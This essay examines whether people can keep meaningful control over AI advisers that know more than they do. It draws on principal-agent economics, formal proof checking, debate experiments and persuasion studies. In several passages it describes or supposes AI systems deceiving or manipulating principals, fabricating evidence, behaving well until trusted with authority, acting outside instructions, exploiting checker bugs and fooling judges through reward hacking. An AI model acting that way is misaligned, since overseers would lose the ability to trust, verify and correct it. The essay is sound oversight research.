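US officers generally prefer to keep people involved in combat decisions, Scharre says, but an opponent whose machines react faster could force them to automate too. He warns that this could lead to a flash war, in which two automated forces escalate against each other before anyone can stop them. A stock exchange can halt all its traders at once and cancel trades afterwards, but nobody has the power to halt two armies or undo a missile strike. If one side pauses alone, it may leave itself defenceless.

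The argument depends on how much speed matters compared with accuracy. Suppose a machine always decides in time and is right 80% of the time, while a person is right 95% of the time but decides in time in only half of cases. The person then makes a correct and timely decision 47.5% of the time, far less often than the machine. If the person decides in time in 90% of cases, that figure rises to 85.5%, which is better than the machine. Competition therefore favours machines for intercepting missiles, but much less clearly for choosing which buildings to bomb. Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, where attacks already happen at machine speed.

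People can judge well in a few minutes. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning system report five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve many more and correctly treated the warning as false. But people under pressure also make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew, and that no AI was involved.

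*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that machines cannot simply replace people in war. It attributes AI's success in business to plentiful data, clear goals and stable institutions, all of which are scarce in war. AI can predict the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. In war, people disagree about much larger questions of value, including what they are fighting for.

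The article also argues that machine learning works best on problems that change slowly, so AI would work less well if it made war change faster. The computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on the US missile defence programme of the 1980s, raised an earlier version of this worry. He argued that software normally becomes reliable because programmers repair it in use, but that they would have no chance to do so during a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

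The article's claim that machine learning is bad at long chains of reasoning is outdated, because AI systems now handle them far better than they did in 2023. Its point about goals holds up better, because computing power cannot settle what a country should want from a war when its own leaders disagree.

Scharre could accept this point. People might keep choosing the aims of a war after losing control of the fighting. Even if fighting well requires human judgement, a military may discard that judgement and discover the mistake only when it loses. Scharre sees value in keeping people in control even if AI becomes better at the relevant reasoning.

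The Iran war suggests another danger, that commanders may pursue whatever their machines do quickly. Feldstein told O'Connor that the targeting systems were built to produce as many valuable targets as possible and did not address whether more strikes would bring victory. He thought leaders had confused producing targets with winning the war. By July the head of US Central Command was reportedly warning that the military had nearly run out of designated targets, but the war was still going in November. In 1960 Wiener had worried that a machine trained on war games might win on points while sacrificing the country's real interests, even its survival.

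### When the rules can't keep up

Machines can act quickly in a world that changes slowly. High-frequency traders make thousands of trades a second under circuit breakers that have changed little since 2013. Slower machines could still change the world quickly. An AI that worked on each problem for a month might produce new weapons faster than governments could respond. The speed argument from AI Impacts mainly concerns this second case, in which legislatures and regulators take months or years to make decisions.

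Recent evidence suggests that AI itself is improving faster. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of internal data from the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. The estimate covers one company and one type of task, so it does not show that other technologies or society are changing twice as fast.

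Even so, a doubling of the pace of AI progress would be a serious problem for lawmakers. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force 40 months later, in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI. If AI progressed twice as fast, a law that took just as long would come into force after the equivalent of 80 months of progress at the old pace.

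Authorities can act much sooner if they already have the power. The SEC took five weeks to approve its first circuit breakers after the flash crash, though the rule that replaced them took almost three years and began as a trial. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US government had used existing export controls to make an AI company withdraw models. Legislatures can therefore save time by granting powers before they are needed, or by passing rules that apply automatically when an AI system reaches a certain level of ability. As with a circuit breaker, someone has to choose the threshold and be able to tell when a system has reached it.

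Regulators often wait for an accident before deciding what to fix. This worked tolerably well for the flash crash, because the market recovered within the hour and regulators had time to write new rules. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted by AI Impacts, points out that rapid progress would leave less time between the first serious warnings and the arrival of highly capable AI agents. Learning from accidents would then be harder, even if regulators worked as quickly as before.

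### Speeding people up or slowing events down

AI may speed up human deliberation too. It can gather evidence, draft laws and alert people to trouble sooner, which would help with the lack of information that Wiener described. But the work people still have to do themselves limits the gain. If that work takes a fraction *h* of the original time, the process can become at most *1/h* times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly.

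Suppose that 16 of the 40 months needed for a law went on research and drafting, and the other 24 on negotiation, consultation and voting. An AI that did the research and drafting instantly would make the process about 1.7 times as fast, which would not quite keep up with a doubling in the pace of AI progress. AI could also shorten the remaining 24 months by negotiating for politicians, but people would then have handed over part of the deliberation they were trying to protect.

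The time AI saves does not always go to more careful thought. If AI halves the time officers need to assess a target, their army can use the time saved to check the target again or to strike twice as often. The second check will be harder to justify if the enemy has chosen to strike more often. Deliberation therefore faces the same competitive pressure with AI's help as without it, unless rivals agree to leave time for it.

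Rules that slow events down also have to bind rivals. A government could require AI companies to wait several months between finishing a model and releasing it. This would give regulators time to test the model, and no company would lose ground to a domestic competitor by waiting. But companies abroad could still release their models without waiting, so a government that feared falling behind would have a reason to shorten or drop the wait.

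Rivalry also makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast things are moving. METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Armies have similar reasons for secrecy. Scharre notes that countries can count each other's tanks and ships but can't easily compare their algorithms, which would make a speed limit on automated weapons hard to verify.

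Rivals sometimes agree to keep people involved. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That decision is rare, and each country is safer if the other takes time over it. An agreement to slow down drones or cyberattacks would be harder to reach, because each side would give up an advantage it could use every day.

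## Who really decides when the adviser knows more?

A person may have all the time she needs to review an AI's advice and still have no good reason to reject it. Suppose an AI picks the better of two options 95% of the time, the person does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of decisions, and the AI will be right in 83% of those disagreements. If she knows this, she should follow the AI whenever they disagree. The AI's choice would then determine every outcome, even though she could still refuse it.

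This is the strongest form of the argument from inferiority, because it doesn't require the person being advised to be lazy or the AI to trick her. She might still overrule the AI in cases she knows it handles badly, but those become rarer as the AI improves. The argument does assume that the AI's goals match hers.

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, dropped that assumption. She imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult. The child must hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make a parent's decisions, such as where the child will live. Of the many applicants, some sincerely want to help, some want only the child's approval and will hide bad news to keep it, and some want the company for their own purposes. All of them can impress an eight-year-old in an interview. A child who chooses badly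 may be penniless before he is old enough to realise the mistake.

The interview stands for training, in which developers reward an AI for behaviour that looks good to them. Developers can test an AI far more thoroughly than a child can test an applicant, and they may find ways to check advice they could not have worked out themselves. But the comparison separates how much an adviser knows from whose interests the adviser serves, which are easy to confuse.

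### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, put these two things into a simple model. A principal must choose one of several projects or do nothing. At first the projects all look alike, and some are so harmful that picking one blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal has a probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and her agent has a probability *e*. There are three possible outcomes:

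- If the principal knows, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her, whatever the agent recommends.
- If only the agent knows, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. On average it is worth *α × B* to her.
- If neither knows, nothing happens.

The number *α* is their congruence. In the simplest version of the model, only one project is worth anything to the principal, and *α* is the chance that the agent likes the same one best. The principal has formal authority throughout, but the agent has real authority in *(1 − E) × e* of cases. Before the cost of learning, she can expect to gain

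*E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B*

Suppose a person understands 5% of the decisions she faces, her AI adviser understands 95%, and a good choice is worth 1. The AI then decides about 90% of cases. She gains about 0.86 per decision if congruence, the chance that the AI's preferred choice is also good for her, is 0.9, and about 0.50 if it is 0.5. Without the AI, she would gain 0.05.

The AI decides the same 90% of cases at either level of congruence. Congruence therefore determines whose ends are served but not who chooses the means, which depends on her being outmatched. People can also have good reason to keep an adviser that serves them badly. Even if congruence fell to 0.1, she would gain 0.14, nearly three times what she could gain alone, so she should go on approving whatever the AI recommends.

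A choice of advisers would help her more than just the right to refuse. If she dismisses an AI with a congruence of 0.5, she loses 0.45 per decision if she has no replacement, but gains 0.36 if she can replace it with an equally knowledgeable one whose congruence is 0.9. Competing AI systems would protect her less if similar training had given them all similar faults.

Aghion and Tirole were writing about human organisations. Shareholders have limited control over a company's board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the divisions below them. Overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority, because a busy or hurried boss learns less about each decision. Pressure to cut costs and act quickly therefore widens any gap in knowledge between people and AI.

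A good adviser also gives the principal less reason to learn. Moving from complete ignorance to full knowledge is worth *(1 − α × e) × B* to her. In the example, that is 1 if she has no AI, about 0.53 if congruence is 0.5, and about 0.15 if it is 0.9. If the effort of studying a decision lowers her payoff by 0.3, she should study it when congruence is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9. Without studying, she would struggle to notice if congruence later declined.

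Principals sometimes let an agent act without approval but keep the power to step in afterwards, though doing so is disruptive. Aghion and Tirole's examples include impeaching a president and taking over a badly run company. A principal should intervene only when the agent's choice harms her more than reversing it would. If people came to depend on an AI so heavily that replacing it would be very disruptive, they would have reason to tolerate very harmful mistakes.

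### What the model leaves out

The principal in the model knows how congruent her agent is. If she knew that his recommendations would harm her on average, she would reject them all and he would have no real authority. But a person relying on an AI may misjudge its congruence. Suppose she believes it is 0.9, when the options the AI prefers actually leave her 0.5 worse off on average. She approves them, expecting to gain 0.86 per decision, but loses 0.40. The AI's real authority depends on how congruent it appears to be, which is why the heir's interviews matter.

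The principal has some leverage if the agent can prove what he knows. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can then withhold approval until he shows that a project is not harmful. This works only if she can verify his evidence. The model also assumes that an agent who knows nothing will admit it, and that nobody can forge proof. A highly capable AI might bluff or fabricate evidence, and the principal would then approve projects she would have rejected had she known the truth.

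An AI might also change what the principal wants. Bales notes that one way to exercise power over people is to influence their preferences and beliefs to suit one's own interests. If an AI persuaded the principal to like what it already preferred, congruence might rise from 0.5 to 0.9. By the formula, her gain would rise from 0.50 to 0.86, even though the AI was making the same choices as before. The change in her preferences could be a real improvement, as when a doctor persuades a patient to care about his blood pressure. It could also be manipulation, and the formula would give the same result in either case.

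Congruence can be low even if the AI has no hidden agenda. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have none, but that they may still act in ways their users do not want. One cause is incomplete instructions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customers' complaints quickly and closes them unresolved. An agent may also rely on information that its principal never sees and would have rejected, such as a seller's own web page. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the difficulty of specifying an AI's goals with that of writing a complete contract, a problem lawyers and economists have studied for decades.

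### An AI with no aims of its own

Handing authority to an AI can cause trouble even if the AI perfectly serves whoever it works for. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to an employer who must give the final say to either an AI or a human employee. In the basic version, the AI picks the employer's favourite option whenever it can identify it. The employee has other interests, such as a truck driver who might detour through a friend's town for lunch.

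If the AI is in charge, the employee may "fall asleep at the wheel". His effort matters only when the AI doesn't know the answer, so he works less hard. Suppose he would always find his own favourite option if he worked alone, and that it is worth 0.8 to the employer on average. If the employer puts an AI in charge that knows the answer half the time, then with the simple effort costs that Athey and colleagues use as an illustration, the employee works half as hard and finds an option only half the time. The employer's average gain falls from 0.8 to 0.7. In this example, an AI with the final say has to know the answer more than 75% of the time before the employer is better off than with no AI.

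An employer might therefore choose a less reliable AI to keep the staff alert. When an employee has the final say, the employer might even prefer an AI biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that he works harder to avoid them. These strategies make sense only while people can make up for the AI's shortcomings. Athey and colleagues find that an employer who could get a perfect AI would give it the final say.

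An employer whose AI pursues the employer's goals would still be in control. Employers also have less reason to give up the right to overrule an AI than the right to overrule a person. Aghion and Tirole argue for giving subordinates formal authority mainly because they show more initiative when the boss can't overrule them, but an AI needs no such encouragement. Companies may therefore keep the formal right to overrule their AI systems long after they have stopped using it, so the survival of that right would be poor evidence that people were making the decisions.

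### How much trust does following every time require?

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, asked when it would be rational for a person to let an agent make any decision that might arise. If the agent shares her values, she must trust its beliefs completely, meaning that whenever she learns it expects an option to be worth at least some amount, she must come to expect that too. If its values may differ from hers, the condition is much stricter. Even if its beliefs are more accurate than hers, she must agree with how it ranks any two actions once she learns what it believes and wants.

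They illustrate the problem with a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alice can open it and take what is inside, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own, she would always open it, for an average of 2. Bob knows more, because he can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If he shared Alice's interests, letting him decide would get her an average of 2.33. But he also gets either a bonus of 4 or a penalty of 3 for opening the box, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when leaving it closed would be better for Alice, and vice versa. Her average falls to 1.92, so she does better deciding for herself.

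Alice might still be right to trust Bob with other decisions. People use financial advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay, because the advice is worth more than the fees. Someone could always follow an AI's advice about her health but ignore its advice on whether to give it control of her bank account. The argument from inferiority therefore does not justify following a better adviser on every subject. But an outmatched person may also be bad at judging where the adviser's interests conflict with her own.

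Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent may face different decisions from those the principal would face. It might find opportunities that she could never have reached, which could make it worth using even if it were somewhat misaligned. It might also have dangerous options that she lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation. Delegating could then leave her worse off, even if she would trust the agent's judgement on any decision she might face herself.

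One natural response is to trust an AI a little at first and extend its authority as it proves itself. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a policy, in which an organisation learns from the results and continually adjusts the AI's authority. This suits frequent decisions with modest stakes but works less well when a single mistake could be disastrous, as Herrmann and colleagues note about trial-and-error learning in general. It could also reward an AI that behaves well only until it has enough authority, like the applicant in Cotra's story who behaves impeccably until the child hands over the company.

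### Does economics support the fear?

In 2019 Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured substitutes for what people want, and some come to seek influence for themselves, until people lose any real ability to steer society. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this did not fit what economists know about principals and agents. Agents can earn agency rents, which are extra gains they make because nobody can see everything they know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. In that case, if an AI did twice as much for people, they would lose about twice as much to these rents and still come out ahead.

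Hanson also pointed out that economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet the resulting losses are usually modest. He knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. His version of Cotra's heir is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune or a kingdom. He suspected that the child would be better off if the available helpers were more capable. Rulers have often had servants more capable than themselves, but those servants have all been human.

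Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, replied that this research does not settle the matter either way. The models usually assume that both the agent and the principal are perfectly rational. After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot represent the accident that many people fear, in which an AI does something catastrophic that nobody had thought of. And most assume that courts can enforce contracts, which might not be true for an AI more powerful than the courts.

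Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario could happen even if AI systems earned only ordinary agency rents, because they could build up wealth and influence and use them later. The models measure how much an agent gains from a job, but not what he does with it afterwards. If he spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, for example, her loss doesn't count as an agency rent.

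In the comments, Hanson answered that people could dismiss any theory by listing its assumptions, and that those who think AI is radically different should show why. He argued that real principals already fail to foresee many things their agents do, and that economists would have good reason to build better models if the ones that left this out were missing much of what goes wrong. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they consulted had learned little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Wei Dai asked why agents would earn any rents if they had to compete for work. Carlier and Davidson then weakened their claim, saying that AI agents could earn rents rather than that they would. Competition may be fierce among AI systems because they are easy to copy, but complex work that is hard to monitor tends to raise rents.

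Aghion and Tirole's formula supports part of Hanson's case. If congruence stays at 0.5 while the AI's chance of understanding a decision rises from 50% to 95%, the person's gain rises from about 0.29 to 0.50. But the AI's share of decisions also rises, from under half to about 90%. Hanson could therefore be right that people gain from smarter agents, and the argument from inferiority could still be right that those agents would make most of the decisions.

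The serious disagreement is about whether congruence would fall as AI became more capable. If it dropped from 0.9 to 0.2 over the same improvement in knowledge, the person's gain would roughly halve, from about 0.48 to 0.23. Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as given, although they note that employers can influence it through recruitment and training. Economic theory can show how much congruence matters, but determining whether it is rising or falling requires evidence about how AI systems behave.

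### Decisions that nobody gave to AI

AI could also take decisions without permission, since a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. Or it could influence people to delegate more. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, quoted by AI Impacts, suggests that AI assistants could manipulate their users emotionally and give them biased information. The users would hand over more and more responsibility, formally approving each step, until the assistants effectively controlled large corporations.

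Someone who is badly outmatched may seem to have little left to lose if the AI stops asking permission. Aghion and Tirole give a separate formula for a principal who can't overrule her agent:

*e × α × B + (1 − e) × E × B*

With the earlier figures and a congruence of 0.5, her average gain falls only from 0.50 to 0.48, because she rarely knew enough to overrule the AI.

But that average treats all decisions alike. The right to refuse is most valuable when a person can see that the AI's goals conflict with her own, even if she understands little else. The clearest case is deciding whether to replace the AI or switch it off. An AI with its own goals would have the most reason to take those decisions away from her.

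Skill alone does not give an AI such goals. Bales summarises the usual argument that some AI systems will pursue goals, and that money and other forms of power help with almost any goal. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act to reduce the risk. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company's models sometimes acted outside their instructions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. These incidents show that an instruction is not enough to keep an AI within its permissions, though they do not show that the models were seeking power over anyone.

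Sienicki and Sienicki argue that written restrictions work only if procedures and technical controls enforce them. Some of those controls work even when the AI understands a decision better than people do. A woman who can't judge an AI's investment advice can still withhold her account password from it, as long as it doesn't persuade her to hand it over.

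## Can people check advice they could not have worked out themselves?

An outmatched person can do more than follow an AI blindly or ignore it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose someone has to find two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If they try each prime number in turn, they need 23 divisions to reach the first one that works, 83. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a single multiplication, which a child could do. The check works even if a liar suggested the numbers, so it doesn't depend on the adviser sharing the child's interests.

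Computer scientists study this gap through interactive proofs, in which a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapted the idea to a person who questions a large language model (LLM). One of their examples is Freivalds' check. Multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check an AI's answer, the verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies it through the original tables and through the answer, and compares the results. This takes about three million multiplications. A wrong answer fails the check at least half the time, and passes ten such checks less than once in 1,000 attempts.

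Spot checks are often much weaker. If a conference schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks only one, an organiser who picks requirements at random has to check 190 of them for a 95% chance of finding the fault. Freivalds' check does better because one wrong number anywhere in the answer is likely to make the comparison fail.

Zhang and colleagues' model also allows for mistakes people make while checking. If a person carries out each of Freivalds' checks correctly 98% of the time, five checks let through fewer than 4% of wrong answers but may reject 10% of right ones. Ten checks let through about 0.1% of wrong answers but may reject 18% of right ones.

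### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released the proof on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the points where a function called zeta equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a known set of exceptions. It has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed.

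The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need 590 days to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he checked all 175,187 files and found no errors. Five days after the release, others at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checking programs accepted.

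The computers could confirm that the code proved a formal statement, but people had to decide whether that statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses a two-line formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem to show how this can go wrong. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The formal version looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false.

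People had little to read for the Riemann proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts 19 lines of formal statements, which cover the hypothesis and a more general version of it. Even so, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, explains that an early draft had a gap. Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis made no exception for the number 1, where zeta has no value. Lean gives every function a value everywhere, and if it had given zeta the value 0 at that point, the formal statement would have been trivially false. Two other mathematicians spotted the gap, which did no harm because the value is in fact about −0.977.

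Some statements are much harder to read. An AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem in algebra, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. According to Xena, nobody had yet claimed to have checked all of the hardest definitions. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed so.

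People also had to trust the checker. Over the summer, AI systems had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that some people wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, though he had not seen one try this without being asked. He set out to make a checker and a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, says Claude wrote both under Breitner's close supervision.

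Claude therefore wrote one of the programs that later checked Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This would have been a serious weakness if people had relied on that program alone. But Lean's official kernel had checked the new checker's proof, and the kernel and several programs by other people also accepted Claude's proof.

None of this required anyone to understand the argument. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof should give people insight. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, so somebody who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can ignore it. But mathematicians who don't understand a proof will find it harder to judge which problem to work on next,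 and may have to ask the AI about that too.

### Which decisions can people check?

The argument from inferiority assumes that *r*, the reviewer's chance of catching an error, falls towards zero as AI improves. For a formal proof, *r* stays close to 1 however far AI surpasses people, as long as reviewers can read the statement being proved and trust the program that checks the proof. But very few decisions come with a proof, and the rest are harder to check, to varying degrees.

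People can quickly check a software change by running the program, and they can undo the change if the program doesn't do what they wanted. But this checks only the cases somebody tries. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take 585 years. A security hole may therefore go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. Programmers can sometimes prove that software is correct, as with Breitner's checker, but they still have to state what "correct" means.

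Doctors can test a drug without understanding how it works by comparing patients who receive it with similar patients who don't, but they usually have to wait a long time for the outcome. If the drug cuts deaths from 10% to 8%, a trial needs about 6,400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If those deaths occur over five years, the trial takes at least that long. If an AI proposed a thousand promising drugs a year, trials would soon run out of patients.

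Advice on economic policy is even harder to check, because a country can seldom try two policies at once. One exception came in 2008, when the US state of Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for public health insurance, which let researchers compare winners with losers. But a central bank cannot assign different interest rates to people at random. If unemployment rises after the bank follows an AI's advice, the AI can reply that it would otherwise have risen further, and the bank may never find out whether that is true.

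There is no agreed standard for judging a choice between values. An AI might estimate how many years of life a country would gain by moving money from schools to hospitals, and how much its children would lose in education. No later event could show that the country had weighed the two wrongly. This limits the argument from inferiority, since an AI can't demonstrate that it is better at such choices the way it can with chess. But if an AI talks someone out of her values, no test would reveal the mistake either.

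Most large decisions combine several of these kinds. The choice of an interest rate depends on a forecast, which people can eventually check against what happens, and on how much unemployment they will accept to reduce inflation. If an AI reports only the recommended rate, it presents a choice of values as a technical finding. People can keep more control by asking for the forecast separately and deciding for themselves how much unemployment to accept.

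The argument from inferiority is most convincing for decisions like economic policy, where skill matters a lot and the evidence arrives late, but AI's lead may be smaller there. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that AI has progressed fastest on tasks a computer can mark, while creative writing and designing experiments have lagged. This is only partly reassuring, because people also struggle to tell how large AI's lead is on tasks they can't mark.

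### Judges who hear both sides

When people can't wait to see how advice turns out, they have to judge the arguments for it. In 2018 the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge could pick the right answer without being able to work it out alone.

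In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The debaters could show the judge short quotations, which a program verified. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

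The judges in that experiment lacked a text, while a person facing a superior AI may lack the ability to follow the subject. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues looked for the same benefit in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using AI models as judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate again helped when the judge could not see a text, though letting the judge read the text helped more. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

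Debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. The comparison favors debate because the experimenters told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time. But when they let the consultant choose its own answer, it convinced the judge equally often whether it was right or wrong, so the judge did not improve on the consultant's own accuracy.

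Two later experiments used human judges who already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covered claims about COVID-19. Among people whose views matched the scientific consensus, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after advice from a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. In the main experiment, each participant chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

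The improvement still leaves people in a weak position, since random guessing would have scored 50%. Combining the votes of several people, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up little more than a quarter of the total.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for debate's mixed record. In their experiments, one AI solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. It did not improve them in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also did less checking of its own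 after the critic responded, and mostly summarised what it had been told.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A good critic seems to help by pointing to something specific the judge can test, such as an input that makes a program fail. This would explain why debate does so well with hidden texts, where a quotation can settle the question. A critic of an economic policy can seldom offer such decisive evidence.

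### When the adviser is persuasive

An adviser who knows more than the person judging the advice may also be better at persuading people of things that aren't true. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 1,242 people take part in a quiz with cash rewards for correct answers. An AI or another person tried to persuade each quiz taker to choose a right or a wrong answer. The AI was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, even though the humans earned a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers scored higher when the AI argued for right answers and lower when it argued for wrong ones.

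The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it to use a particular strategy made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than tailoring arguments to the individual. The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with factual claims.

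The researchers then checked more than 466,000 of those claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, a conversation moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 30% of the AI's claims were inaccurate. Listeners can't look up twenty claims mid-conversation, so a long list of claims can persuade them even if many are false.

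AI can still be better at persuading people of the truth than of falsehoods if it is required to be accurate. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 people talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model was about as good at strengthening belief in the theory as at weakening it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracies.

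These experiments measured short conversations, whereas a manager who takes an AI's advice for years can compare it with results. The experiments still show that *r* can depend on the adviser. If the AI in the refund example argued for its decisions so well that the reviewer caught only a quarter of its errors instead of half, the threshold for review would double from $1,200 to $2,400. The company might then drop the review because its AI had become more persuasive, even if the AI made as many errors as before.

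Developers could train AI systems to win debates, but this might teach the systems to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one study, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to fool the judge. Reward hacking is when an AI earns a high score without doing the task properly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training led to less of it than a standard method that uses feedback from another AI.

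### AI systems that check one another

If people can't judge an AI's advice, they might ask a second AI. Suppose each system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only one question in 400. They disagree on 9.5% of questions, and people can concentrate on those. But if the systems share half their errors, both are wrong on one question in 40, and people get no warning because the two answers agree. Adding more systems with the same blind spot would not expose these shared errors.

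Carro and colleagues found signs of this when they used AI models as judges and gave some of them false beliefs about the topic. When panels of seven copies of one model discussed a debate among themselves, their accuracy slipped from 50.9% to 48.1%. Mixed panels of seven, drawn from five different models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of three copies, outnumbered judges changed their minds 26% of the time when they were right but only 18% of the time when they were wrong. In mixed panels, outnumbered judges changed their minds more often when they were wrong.

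The best example of AI checking AI is the set of programs that verified the Riemann proof. Different people wrote them in different programming languages, so one mistake was unlikely to affect them all. De Moura describes how Breitner used AI to translate his checker from Lean into Rust, since the same bug was very unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers. It is harder to get this independence from language models trained on much of the same text. Systems that would gain from a person's mistake would also have no reason to expose it, so people need advisers whose interests conflict.

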